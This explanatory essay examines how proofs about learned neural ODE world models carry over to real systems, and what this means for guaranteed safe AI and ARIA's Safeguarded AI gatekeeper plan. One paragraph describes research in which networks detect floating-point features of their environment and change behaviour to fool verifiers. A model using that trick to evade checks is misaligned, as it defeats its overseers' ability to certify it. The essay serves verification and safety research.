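# What neural ODE verification teaches about proving AI safety against learned world models

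## Proofs about a model and claims about the world

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers can't write such a proof about a physical car or chemical reactor, so they write one about a mathematical model of it. The result applies to the real machine only as far as the model fits. According to *Alignment Monitoring* (2025), the field has traditionally assumed that the fit is good. Control engineers call a bad fit "model-plant mismatch", where the plant is the machine or process under control.

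That assumption is harder to make when the model is a neural network fitted to data, because no one derived its equations from known physics. A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is one of the simplest models of this kind, simple enough that we can lay out exactly each step from proof to physical claim.

Guaranteed safe AI relies on the same inference on a much larger scale. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this name to a family of proposals that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification formally states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification. The proof holds relative to the world model, so anyone who relies on it must infer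 that the result also holds in the world, as an engineer must with a learned model of a pump.

### Differential equations and neural ODEs

A differential equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes, and the quantity itself then follows from its starting value. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, use a water tank as their running example. If x is the water level and f is the net inflow, the equation is

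dx/dt = f.

A controller measures the level x and resets the inflow at least once every τ seconds. It never chooses an inflow greater than (m − x)/τ, where m is the height of the brim. Before the next reset, the level can rise by at most τ times the inflow, so it ends no higher than x + (m − x) = m, and the tank never overflows.

The proof is complete, but it applies only to the equation. Mitsch and Platzer point out that the equation leaves out disturbances in the pipes and the water level's effect on the flow. If a real valve lets in more water than the controller commanded, the tank can overflow even though the proof is correct.

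Most systems need more than one number to describe their state. A standard model of predators and prey tracks two populations, x for prey and y for predators:

dx/dt = ax − bxy,  dy/dt = cxy − dy,

where a, b, c and d are positive constants (the d in front of the last y is one of them). For every pair (x, y) the right-hand sides give a direction and speed of change. One can picture an arrow attached to every point of the plane. The function that supplies these arrows is the vector field, and a trajectory is the path that follows them from a given starting state.

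Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, introduced neural ODEs by letting a neural network supply the arrows:

dh/dt = f(h, t, θ),

where h is the state, t is time and θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. An ordinary numerical solver then computes the trajectory. Their main interest was a new kind of deep network, in which a continuous flow takes the place of a stack of layers, but they also fitted the model to time series. From 1,000 noisy two-dimensional spirals, with 30 sampled points on each, their model predicted the continuation with a root-mean-square error of 0.164, against 0.394 for a conventional recurrent network.

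Fitting a neural ODE to a physical system works in much the same way. Someone records trajectories of the system. The solver runs the network from the same starting states, and a training algorithm adjusts θ to shrink the average squared distance between predicted and recorded states. The trained network gives an arrow at every state, including states that no recorded path came near.

### Reachable sets and sound verifiers

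A single trajectory shows what happens from one starting state. Safety questions concern a range of starting states, because nobody knows the starting state exactly. The reachable set at time t contains every state the system can be in at t, given a set of possible starting states. For systems with control inputs and disturbances, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) defines the reachable set over all admissible values of both. The model is safe over a horizon T if its reachable set contains no state from the unsafe set U at any time up to T.

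There are infinitely many starting states, so a computer cannot try them one by one. Verification tools instead pass a geometric shape containing all of them through the equation, enlarging it wherever they cannot compute its exact form. The result is an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the model can reach and possibly others. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, call a computed set sound if it contains the model's resulting state for every starting state in the given range. Their method is sound but incomplete, meaning that the computed set may include states the model never reaches. The model is therefore safe if the computed set misses U, but an overlap with U does not prove it unsafe, because the model may never reach the states in the overlap.

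In their cruise-control study, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues verified a neural network that controls a car's distance to the car in front. The tool must prove that this distance never falls below a safe value. They ran the same controller against three models of the vehicles: the benchmark's original model, and a linear and a nonlinear neural ODE, both fitted to simulation data. The controller was proved safe with all three, and the reachable sets were broadly similar. Computation took 14.9 seconds for the original, 0.86 for the linear neural ODE and 998.7 for the nonlinear one. The agreement is decent evidence that the learned models resemble the original under those conditions. But the original is also a set of equations, and the argument uses no road tests, so the proofs cover only the models.

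Even a proof about the network itself may not hold once the network is deployed. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) observe in *No Soundness in the Real World* that verifiers bound what a network would output in exact arithmetic, whereas a deployed network runs in floating point, where rounding depends on the order and precision of the operations. They fooled every verifier they tested with networks that detect such features of their environment and change behaviour accordingly. This problem does not affect a neural ODE that serves only as a model of a machine, because nobody deploys it, but it does affect a neural controller in the same loop.

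### Safe model, accurate model, safe system

Verifying a neural ODE proves that the model is safe, in the sense that its reachable set avoids U. A good test score shows that the model's predictions were close to measurements not used to fit it. The goal is to know that the real system is safe, but this does not follow from those two results.

The inference can fail because the data cover too few of the system's possible states. In *MPINeuralODE*, Yang, Malpica-Morales and colleagues (2026) fitted a plain neural ODE to the predator-prey equations above, and it reproduced its training trajectories well. From starting populations outside the training set, however, the learned system spiralled instead of following the closed loops of the true system, in which both populations rise and fall forever. Some of the learned paths also crossed the axes, which would mean negative numbers of animals.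 A test from those starting states would have revealed the error, so this case is mainly a warning about where test data come from.

Accuracy on test data from the right region does not establish that a model matches the real system either. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained networks on the Lorenz system, a chaotic three-variable model of atmospheric convection in which tiny differences grow quickly. One neural ODE had an average relative error below 5% on 8,000 test points drawn from the states the system visits. No model could track a chaotic path for long, but this one also got the long-run pattern wrong, producing an orbit unlike almost any orbit of the true system. A second network, trained to match the derivatives of the system's motion as well, reproduced the pattern closely. The two networks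 had similar test errors, so comparing those errors would not have shown which one got the long-run pattern right.

The cleanest case has an error in one place only. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, simulated a cart on a line with a wall across its path, together with a model that is identical except that the wall is missing. The acceptance test compares the two on randomly driven runs. If a random run hits the wall with probability r, then N independent runs all miss it with probability

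(1 − r)^N.

In the rarest setting r was 0.0024, so a hundred test runs all miss the wall about 79% of the time. When that happens, the model passes with no error. A planner that used the model drove toward a reward beyond the wall and ended up pinned against the wall in every episode.

This example can easily be extended into a failed safety proof. Suppose the wall is at position 10 and safety requires the cart to end the run past position 11, clear of a crossing. A verifier can prove that the model, which has no wall, meets this requirement if the cart is pushed right at full force throughout. The proof is correct and the test score is perfect, but the wall stops the real cart on the crossing.

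Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* that assuming a smooth system, without abrupt features such as walls, does not help by itself. Given finitely many observed transitions and a plan that passes through an unobserved region, they construct two smooth systems that agree on every observation but diverge once the plan enters that region. Good test results are still evidence, and a model that fails the tests deserves no trust, but passing them cannot rule out the second system without a further assumption.

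*Reduced-Order Models* (2026) makes the related criticism that researchers score learned world models on predictive fidelity, while the decision to deploy one in a critical system depends on what happens when it is wrong and whether anyone will know beforehand.

### The transfer argument

The step from "safe in the model" to "safe in the world" can still be valid. It needs four premises.

1. The proof premise: throughout the horizon, the model's reachable set stays at least a distance m from the unsafe set. This distance is the safety margin.
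2. The correspondence premise: model states match states of the world, and the real system starts somewhere in the range of starting states that the verifier used.
3. The error premise: the mismatch bound, an upper limit b on the distance between the true trajectory and the model's trajectory from the same start, is smaller than m everywhere the system goes.
4. The specification premise: the unsafe set captures the harm that people want to avoid.

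The conclusion then follows from the triangle inequality. At a given time, let z be the model's state, x the true state and u any unsafe state. The distance from z to u is at least m, and the distance from z to x is at most b, so the distance from x to u is at least m − b. Because m − b is greater than zero, the true state is safe. Over-approximating the reachable set does not invalidate this argument, because it can only make the computed margin smaller than the real one.

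Suppose a model of a heated vessel predicts a peak temperature of 78 degrees and the limit is 80, leaving a margin of 2 degrees. If the mismatch bound is 1 degree, the true peak is at most 79 degrees, so the vessel is safe.

If the bound is 3 degrees, the true peak lies between 75 and 81, which proves neither that the vessel is safe nor that it is unsafe. The vessel may well peak at 76 every day. Proving danger would take a different result, such as a predicted peak of 84 with the same bound, which would put the true peak at 81 or more. Huang and colleagues build this asymmetry into their method. The set it computes already includes an allowance for model error. The method certifies a plan when the set's radius is smaller than the distance from its centre to the unsafe region. Otherwise it gives no certificate, which does not mean the plan is unsafe. An engineer who gets no conclusion can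 look for a tighter bound or run the vessel cooler. A predicted peak of 76 with a bound of 3 gives a true peak of at most 79, which is safe again.

A sound verifier can check only the proof premise, which is that 78 is the highest temperature the model reaches from any permitted starting state. The correspondence premise fails if the model's variable is the temperature at a sensor on the vessel wall while the hottest point is in the core. Further computation on the model would not reveal this mismatch.

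The error premise is the most demanding because the bound must hold everywhere. If the average test error is half a degree, the error at some points can be larger. A worst-case error measured at moderate temperatures is also weak evidence about the error near 78, where operators may have taken few measurements because they keep away from the limit. A system in use may also visit states where nobody tested the model. In the cart experiments, Aguilar Martín found that 1.9% of the misled planner's queries to its model fell in the region where the acceptance test was provably informative. A bound that holds everywhere requires an assumption about how the true system behaves between observations. Mitsch and Platzer note that safety guarantees are impossible without some limit on how far the system can depart from the model.

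The specification premise is that 80 degrees is the right limit. If the vessel's seal degrades after an hour at 75 degrees, a vessel that never exceeds 79 satisfies the specification but can still leak. A better temperature model would not prevent this, because the model already predicted the temperature correctly.

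## What guaranteed safe AI proposals require of a world model

A verifier can prove some properties of an AI system without a model of its surroundings, such as that tiny changes to an image never change the label a network gives it. But whether the system's output injures someone depends on what happens after the output leaves the system. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish outputs from outcomes in this way, and they include a world model because many safety specifications concern outcomes.

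Under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, the world model should cover every potential future effect of the AI system and its environment that bears on the safety specification, and should over-approximate those effects where feasible. It can leave out everything else, so how much of the world it must contain depends on the specification. For example, the model needs some physics of heat if the specification is that a vessel stays below 80 degrees, but it needs much more if the specification is that no human comes to harm.

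### Separate scales for the model, the specification and the verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues give each of the three components its own scale, which grades approaches by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The scale for world models runs from 0 to 5.

| Level | World model | Grounds for trusting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the code | No explicit assumptions to examine |
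| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions alone |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models | Tests of whether it gives enough weight to models that people have written |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-generated | A full audit by human experts in the domain |
| 4 | Models of real-world phenomena | A formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law |
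| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | No model to trust |

A sound abstraction is a simplified model that allows everything the detailed system can do, so a safety proof for the simplified model also holds for the detailed system. It is an over-approximation of a whole model.

The scale for specifications runs from 0, no specification, to 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want in all contexts. Hand-written rules for limited, tractable properties are at level 3. The scale for verifiers starts at no guarantee and moves through various kinds of testing. At level 9 the verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or higher for a strong guarantee, so even a verifier that relies on coverage must show how much of the state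 space it has not examined.

The cruise-control proofs from the previous section show why separate scales are useful. Their sound verifier would score 9 and their minimum-distance rule would score 3. The neural ODE, a trained black-box simulator, would score 1, and improving the verifier would not raise that score.

Engineers have written adequate models by hand for settings they know or control, such as aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this can work for an AI system that deals directly with human users, the world economy or fragile ecosystems. For such systems, they expect machine learning to build much of the model, and they describe two main routes. Language models could write probabilistic programs, which are code that computes how likely various outcomes are. People could read this code, but making its predictions accurate would be hard. Alternatively, a learning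 system could infer a probability distribution over many candidate models from data, a route that their co-author Yoshua Bengio pursues. Exact inference usually takes too much computation, so they suggest approximations that improve as more computation is used.

One AI system can use models from several levels. The paper suggests very rigorous models for sensors and weaker ones for social behaviour, where the same rigour isn't achievable. A guarantee that depends on both can then fail because of errors in the weaker model.

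### How uncertainty enters

An ordinary neural ODE returns one next state. The world model in Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition takes a state s and an action a and returns a set of probability distributions:

m(s, a) = {P₁, P₂, …}.

Each probability distribution covers what happens next and what the AI system observes. Its probabilities express Bayesian uncertainty, the kind that can be given odds, and the world model uses several distributions to express Knightian uncertainty, where nobody knows the odds.

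Suppose the heated vessel has one of two cooling pumps, and the records don't show which. One pump fails on 1% of starts and the other on 3%. There is no basis for assigning odds to the two pumps, so the model returns both distributions, and a verifier must use 3% to get a safe bound.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same approach for people. The model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier checks the specification against all of them, so nobody has to predict what a particular person will do. But if the set is too broad, every useful plan can fail. For example, if it includes a pedestrian leaping in front of any passing car, the verifier can approve a plan only if the car stays parked. If engineers remove that behaviour from the set, they are again making an empirical claim about pedestrians.

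None of this helps when reality lies outside the set. In the cart experiment, the model lacked a wall, and adding uncertainty about friction would not have accounted for it.

For errors of that kind the authors offer what they call a very simple example. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far. If a policy is provably safe in the model for n steps, it is safe in the world with probability at least

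(1 − ε)^n.

With ε at 0.1% and a horizon of 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 37%. The true probability may be much higher, because a wrong prediction need not lead to harm.

The formula also doesn't specify how to obtain ε, which has to describe the states that the verified policy visits. The cart rarely reached the wall in random test runs but always reached it under the planner, so an engineer who took ε from the random runs would have set it far too low for the planner.

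### Proof-carrying code and physical hardware

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes running powerful AI as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. Chips would not run code without such a proof. Other hardware would also need a proof of safety before taking physical actions, such as synthesising DNA.

Tegmark and Omohundro give learning a smaller role than the other proposals do. They expect neural networks to discover knowledge and algorithms but don't expect the deployed system to be a neural network. AI tools would turn what a network has learned into ordinary code and then prove properties of that code. Humans, with AI assistance, would keep control of the specification.

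A world model is still necessary. Tegmark and Omohundro call for precise formal models of the hardware, of what an attacker can do and of which outcomes are acceptable. Such a model might be manageable for a lock that opens only with the right key. But they also want design tools that produce a molecule only if it is provably safe for humans, which requires a model of human biology. Both later co-wrote the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which acknowledges in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic. Toxicity depends on facts about human cells that someone has to learn from observation.

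Chips have the same problem. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack in which someone hides a tiny capacitor in a chip's circuitry. Each time a rare instruction runs, it charges the capacitor a little, and eventually the capacitor opens a back door. A correct proof about the chip's intended logic could miss this attack because that logic doesn't include the capacitor. They propose protecting the manufacturing process and designing chips so that sensors can inspect them for tampering.

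Guaranteed safe AI proposals treat the gap between a formal description and a physical device as a research challenge. According to these proposals, any physical system can be approximated as a computation, so a key task is to bound the approximation errors and derive practical bounds on behaviour from them. This is the error premise of the transfer argument, and the proposals list it among the problems still to solve, along with proofs that bound the probability of a bad outcome.

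One of Tegmark and Omohundro's arguments for needing proofs depends on closing this gap. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that if a statement cannot be proved from a set of axioms, some structure satisfies the axioms and violates the statement. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way for it to fail, which a capable adversary may find. But the theorem implies only that some structure satisfying the axioms is unsafe. The actual device may be a different structure, kept safe by a fact that the axioms omit, so their conclusion follows only if the axioms specify the device exactly.

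### ARIA's gatekeeper plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build a working version. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of an ARIA programme, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an autonomous AI system operate only after checking a proof about its behaviour in a mathematical model of its environment.

People and AI would write the model together. Fine-tuned AI systems would read scientific papers and data, talk with experts and propose changes to the model. Human auditors would review every change, as programmers review each other's code. Dalrymple insists on human audit because everyone would take the model as the truth about what might happen in the environment, and the whole certification would depend on it. If the auditing worked, the model would reach level 3.

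The plan could accommodate neural ODEs. Differential equations come first in Dalrymple's list of the modelling languages that the programme hoped to unify, and the common language also had to express neural networks. However, a neural ODE would be harder to audit. A reviewer can read the water-tank equation and notice that it omits disturbances in the pipes, but cannot spot such an omission by reading a table of fitted weights.

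Dalrymple also limited the first applications to systems where an accurate model is more likely. Scientists should already have a solid informal understanding of the system and be able to measure it in enough detail. The system should be predictable in principle, meaning that small differences in the starting state do not grow into large forecast errors. It should also have an existing predictor or controller to compare against. Candidates included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and predicting the weather, although weather meets the predictability condition only over short horizons.

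### The change of direction in 2025 and 2026

The original plan reserved £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to develop AI that helps write world models, searches for proofs and trains controllers that a verifier can certify. ARIA scheduled this work from early 2026 to the end of 2027, but stopped the selection in November 2025, shortly before applications closed.

Dalrymple explains the decision in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities a dedicated team would have developed now seemed likely to arrive anyway. The programme's toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs had been aimed narrowly at controllers for physical systems, and ARIA chose to widen it to cover software, hardware and teams of AI agents as well. Dalrymple's leading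 idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet links that power grids and water systems use.

According to the *Safeguarded AI* web page, ARIA then dropped a planned second funding call for physical applications and moved the programme's main focus to cybersecurity. The physical demonstrations were supposed to show a way of deploying AI with much less risk than open access through a chat interface. They assumed that developers might hold back high-risk models with both civilian and harmful uses, an assumption ARIA now considers false.

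Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, adds a political reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026. International agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely, at least in time to matter, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. The £18 million went to the toolkit. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, but the programme ends in 2027.

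By late 2026 the programme had a budget of £59 million, of which £22 million supported eight cybersecurity projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA still accepts proposals on a rolling basis. Applicants must prove key security properties under explicit assumptions about attackers, and a separate team then attacks the verified software. Earlier work on physical applications continues on a smaller scale. One team interviewed more than 80 people in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

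ARIA's stated reasons for the change concern the pace of AI and the prospects for agreement, not a failed attempt to model a power grid, so the change is poor evidence that such models are infeasible. It does postpone the test of whether they are feasible, because cybersecurity demands less of the world model. Engineers designed processors and programming languages to follow written rules, so much of the model exists before the proof begins. As a precedent, Ammann cites a project by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified software components withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Keeping hackers out of a helicopter's software requires a model of the software and the attacker, but not of flying conditions such as wind.

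Ammann suggests that verification of scientific models of the climate or epidemics may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness. Consistency is useful because it rules out internal contradictions, but a consistent model can still omit something that exists in the real world, such as a wall.

### What each proposal asks of its model

The proposals ask different things of their models, and the table compares them by domain, horizon, tolerated harm and response to error.

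| Proposal | Domain the model must cover | Horizon | Tolerated probability of harm | If the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple and colleagues | Everything relevant to the specification, from a program's inputs to the climate | Unlimited, or finite with a new verification at the end | Whatever society's risk criteria allow | A monitor disables the AI system and a backup takes over |
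| Tegmark and Omohundro | Hardware, attackers and, for some uses, human biology | No general limit, with optional expiry dates for AI programs | Zero where a proof exists; proofs of probability limits are future work | Sensors detect tampering and the device erases its keys |
| Dalrymple, 2024 plan | Narrow, well-understood systems such as power grids | Between two times named in each proof | Below 1 in 10,000 in an example specification | A monitor flags the mismatch; a backup controller can take over |
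| Ammann, 2026 plan | Security-critical software first, physical systems later | Depends on the application | An upper limit written into each specification | Attack exercises before use; monitors and backups for physical systems |

A power grid shows what the narrow version involves. Dalrymple's example specification has the form

P(someone is harmed under the AI controller but would not have been had it done nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

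The model must therefore predict both what happens if the controller acts and what happens if it does nothing. Operators can check only the first prediction against what happened.

The example doesn't specify a time period, which affects how small ε must be. Suppose the controller acts every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year. Under the simple formula above, keeping the total probability of a model error below 10⁻⁴ for a year requires ε to be about one in a billion per step. No feasible amount of testing could establish that bound directly, so it would have to come from known physics and wide safety margins. Both are available for grids, since engineers understand electrical flow well and already run grids with reserves.

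Dalrymple and colleagues suggest shorter horizons as another way to ease the requirements. The AI system would run for a limited time and then shut down or enter a safe mode unless it passed verification again. With a horizon of one day, the controller takes 288 steps and ε can be about one in three million. But the daily risks add up, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ per day allows a risk of about 3.6% over a year.

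Backup controllers address part of what remains. In one design that Dalrymple cites, the verifier must confirm before each action that the backup could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If it can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over immediately, relying on the confirmation from the previous step. Because these confirmations depend on a model, Dalrymple's thesis and the paper with colleagues both add a monitor that compares incoming measurements with the model's predictions. Monitoring suits a grid whose frequency drifts before anything breaks, but it would have done little for the cart because there was no sign of the wall before the collision.

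Most of these advantages disappear when the system is a general agent. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' more ambitious examples is an AI system that designs climate interventions and proves that they will stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. Its model would have to cover the atmosphere, living things and the effects of untried interventions. They also warn that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations, so its designers should assume that conditions will move away from those in the data. A household robot's model must include the people in the house, and for an agent with no fixed task, nobody can list in advance what the model may leave out.

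The tolerated risk is also much less definite for a general agent. Dalrymple hoped that systems with quantitative guarantees would eventually defend humanity against rogue AI. In a game-theoretic appendix to the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple examines whether rival developers would agree to use only such systems. The analysis assumes that they have a 0.6% chance of causing a catastrophic accident, compared with 50% for mainstream AI. Deriving the 0.6% would require a world model of roughly everything the systems could affect and an estimate of how often that model is wrong.

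## What has been proved about neural ODEs

The proofs that guaranteed safe AI calls for already exist for neural ODEs, while those for power grids and climate models are still mostly plans. Researchers have been computing reachable sets for neural ODEs since the early 2020s, so we can examine how large a model and how long a horizon each theorem covers, and ask what connects it to a physical system.

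### Moving a set of states through the equation

The set of starting states is usually a box, with one interval per state variable. A verifier computes a set that contains every state the model can reach from this box after a short time step. It then uses that set as the starting set for the next step, and repeats this until it reaches the time horizon.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a short argument by induction that every enclosure is sound, meaning that it contains every state the model can be in at that step. The first enclosure is the starting set itself, so it is sound. Moving a set forward reaches every state that any smaller set inside it would reach. So if the enclosure at step k is sound, the enclosure at step k + 1 is sound too.

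Most of the difficulty is in the single step. Every tool that entered the nonlinear category of ARCH-COMP, the field's annual competition, in the past five years relies on Taylor expansions. Many of these tools use a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, describe how a tool builds one. The solution of a differential equation satisfies

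x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds.

The tool puts a rough guess for x into the right-hand side, gets a better guess on the left, and repeats until it has a good polynomial. Then it picks an error interval and runs the polynomial plus the interval through the same formula. If the new error fits inside the chosen interval, the true solution must lie within that interval of the polynomial. Otherwise the tool widens the interval and repeats the check.

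As an example, let x be the temperature of a vessel above its surroundings, cooling according to dx/dt = −x, with x₀ somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1. Two rounds give the polynomial x₀(1 − t + t²/2). Take a time step of 0.1 and guess an error of at most 0.001. Running both through the formula leaves an error of at most

x₀t³/6 + 0.001t ≤ 0.00018 + 0.0001 < 0.0003.

This is smaller than the guess, so the guess holds. At t = 0.1 the polynomial equals 0.905x₀, and every possible state lies between 0.8135 and 0.9965.

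In a neural ODE, f is a network, and its integral rarely has a convenient formula. Shen and Chou therefore replace the network with a linear function plus an error interval, valid only over the current enclosure. They compute both with CROWN, which works backwards from the network's output to its input. The rest of the step is the same as for an equation without a network.

At each step, the tool compares the enclosure with the unsafe set. Xie and Alanwar's program returns PROVEN if the enclosures show that the specification holds and UNKNOWN otherwise.

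These tools prove things about different mathematical objects. Xie and Alanwar's certificates cover the formula that a simulator uses to move from one time step to the next, but not the small difference between that formula and the differential equation. Xie and Alanwar explain how to include that difference and the states between steps. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023) presents a method that propagates bounds through the numerical solver, including its choices of step size. The solver is the right object to verify for an image classifier built from a neural ODE, because the user gets the solver's output. In a model of a vessel, the solver only approximates the equation, so its error needs a bound too.

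The proofs also depend on the verifier's code being correct. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) describes a separate checker for Taylor-model computations on polynomial equations and reports that the work uncovered soundness bugs in two existing implementations. A tool with such a bug can produce an enclosure that misses some reachable states.

### Why enclosures grow even when the model is perfect

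Even if the learned model matches reality exactly, the enclosures can grow until they are useless. Part of the growth may be real, because in some systems neighbouring states move apart, so the reachable set itself grows. The rest is over-approximation introduced by the verifier.

A rotating system shows this most clearly. The equations

dx/dt = y,  dy/dt = −x

carry every point around the origin at a constant speed. A square of starting states turns with them, and after a full turn it is back where it began, at its original size. Now suppose the verifier can store only upright boxes. After each step it has to draw an upright box around a tilted square, and the next step starts from that larger box. With steps of 45 degrees, each box is √2 times as wide as the one before, so after eight steps the box is 16 times as wide as the original. Smaller steps reduce the polynomial's error but make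 this problem worse. With steps of one degree, the box ends the turn about 480 times as wide.

This is called the wrapping effect. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), it often made errors compound rapidly when researchers simply chained a network's bounds to those of the system it controlled. Shen and Chou tested an interval-based tool on hand-written equations for a quadrotor drone, and its enclosures overflowed to infinite volume in up to 95% of runs.

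The main remedy is for the verifier to store the current state as a function of the starting state, so that a tilted square can stay tilted. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a tool with a fast mode that computes fresh bounds at every step and a tighter mode that carries forward bounds that are linear in the starting state and the disturbances.

Wide sets also cause trouble because a Taylor polynomial is very accurate near the point it is built around, but a verifier needs it to be accurate over the whole enclosure. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on the interval from −1 to 1, Xie and Alanwar found that a Taylor enclosure of degree 10 was 30 million times wider than the true range. Raising the degree made the enclosure even wider. Although the function is smooth on this interval, it becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers ±i/5, so its Taylor series around zero converges only within 0.2 of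 zero. A Chebyshev polynomial, which is fitted to the whole interval, gave an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

The same limit affects the smooth switches that many modern controllers use to blend one mode into another, and it tightens as the switch gets sharper. When Xie and Alanwar replaced Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev ones, some specifications for the same systems changed from UNKNOWN to PROVEN, so a failed proof may reflect only the choice of polynomial.

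A verifier can also split the starting set and analyze each piece separately. In one of Shen and Chou's tests, using eight pieces cut the enclosure's volume from 91.9 to 27.6, while the running time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. But halving every variable's range produces 2ⁿ pieces for n variables, which is about a million when n is 20.

Better engineering can't make every neural ODE easy to verify. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that, for a class of neural ODEs with only five state variables, it is hard to decide whether a trajectory computed in discrete steps enters a target region within T steps. When difficulty is measured against T, the problem is NP-complete, so it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. When difficulty is measured against the number of digits in T, the problem is NEXP-complete, which is a much harder class. With no limit on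 the number of steps, no algorithm can decide every case. The proof makes a neural ODE simulate a computer, with integration time serving as computing time. These are worst-case results, so a particular neural ODE, such as one fitted to a pump, may still be easy to verify.

### The verified models and their links to real systems

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues timed their 2022 tool, which produced the cruise-control proofs, on a damped oscillator modelled with two, three and four state variables. The fastest of their four methods took 34, 146 and 441 seconds respectively. The other three exceeded the two-hour limit at four variables. Flow*, an established verifier for ordinary nonlinear equations, timed out on every nonlinear neural ODE they gave it. Analysing 2 seconds of motion for a controlled cart-pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, took their tool 835 seconds and the rival tool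 JuliaReach 36 seconds.

Linear neural ODEs were far easier to verify. The tool analyzed an image classifier whose linear neural ODE layer has 2,704 state variables, taking at most about half an hour per image. This case also has no gap between model and world, because the classifier is the system people would deploy. The theorem is that small changes to the pixels do not change the label, though the label may still be wrong.

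The oscillator, spiral and cart-pole proofs are about benchmark networks, and the study includes no measurements from a physical oscillator or cart. The cruise-control study comes closest to connecting learned models to the system they represent, since it compares the models' reachable sets with those of the original equations.

Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *GoTube*, accepted a weaker guarantee to reach longer time horizons. Their program draws random starting states from the surface of a ball, which is enough because these equations carry the boundary of a set to the boundary of its image. It computes a trajectory from each state and records the largest distance from the trajectory that starts at the ball's center. It multiplies that distance by a factor such as 1.1 to get the radius of an enclosing ball. It then uses estimates of how sensitive the trajectories are to their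 starting points to calculate how much of the surface the samples account for, and it keeps sampling until it reaches a chosen confidence level.

GoTube computes each ball from the original starting states, not from the previous ball, so wrapping errors don't build up. On a model of a simple car, the enclosures of three deterministic tools had blown up by about 20 seconds. GoTube reached 40 seconds at 99% confidence, using 20,000 samples and an hour of computation. It also handled a learned network with 16 state variables over a 2-second horizon.

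The 99% describes the random sampling of the model's trajectories, not the probability that a real car will stay inside the tube. An ordinary numerical solver computes the trajectories, and the algorithm has no separate term for the solver's error. Gruenbacher and colleagues wanted to know whether the learned 16-variable network itself oscillates, and a theorem about the network can answer that.

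Interval methods go the other way, keeping the deterministic guarantee and giving up tightness. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, track only the lowest and highest corners of a box. They rewrite the vector field f as a function g(x, x̂) that rises with x, falls with x̂, and equals f when x = x̂. The equations for the two corners are then

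dx/dt = g(x, x̂),  dx̂/dt = g(x̂, x).

Roughly, the upper corner uses the warmest surroundings in the box if warmth speeds up a reaction, and the coolest if warmth slows it down. One trajectory with twice as many variables therefore bounds all the others, and the method needs only limits on f's partial derivatives.

On a two-variable spiral, the interval method took 0.66 seconds, while CORA, a tool with more flexible shapes, took 19.6. But the interval method's boxes were very loose, scoring 24.6 against CORA's 1.6 on a measure where lower is tighter, because spirals rotate and upright boxes handle rotation badly. On a five-variable system that settles towards a fixed point, the interval method scored 2.3 for one pair of variables and CORA scored 1.3. NNV 2.0 (a later version of the software that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues extended) scored 2.5. Both systems are benchmark neural ODEs with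 no physical counterpart in the study.

Shen and Chou's tool, which runs on graphics processors, handled the most state variables of the recent examples. It enclosed the motion of six coupled drones with 72 state variables in 0.2 seconds. In the position variables, the enclosure averaged 1.37 times the size of the set found by simulating 100,000 starting states. The drones' equations were written by hand, so this result doesn't show that anyone can verify a learned neural ODE of that size. In continuous time, the enclosures became much looser as the horizon grew to five times its original length, and some became infinite.

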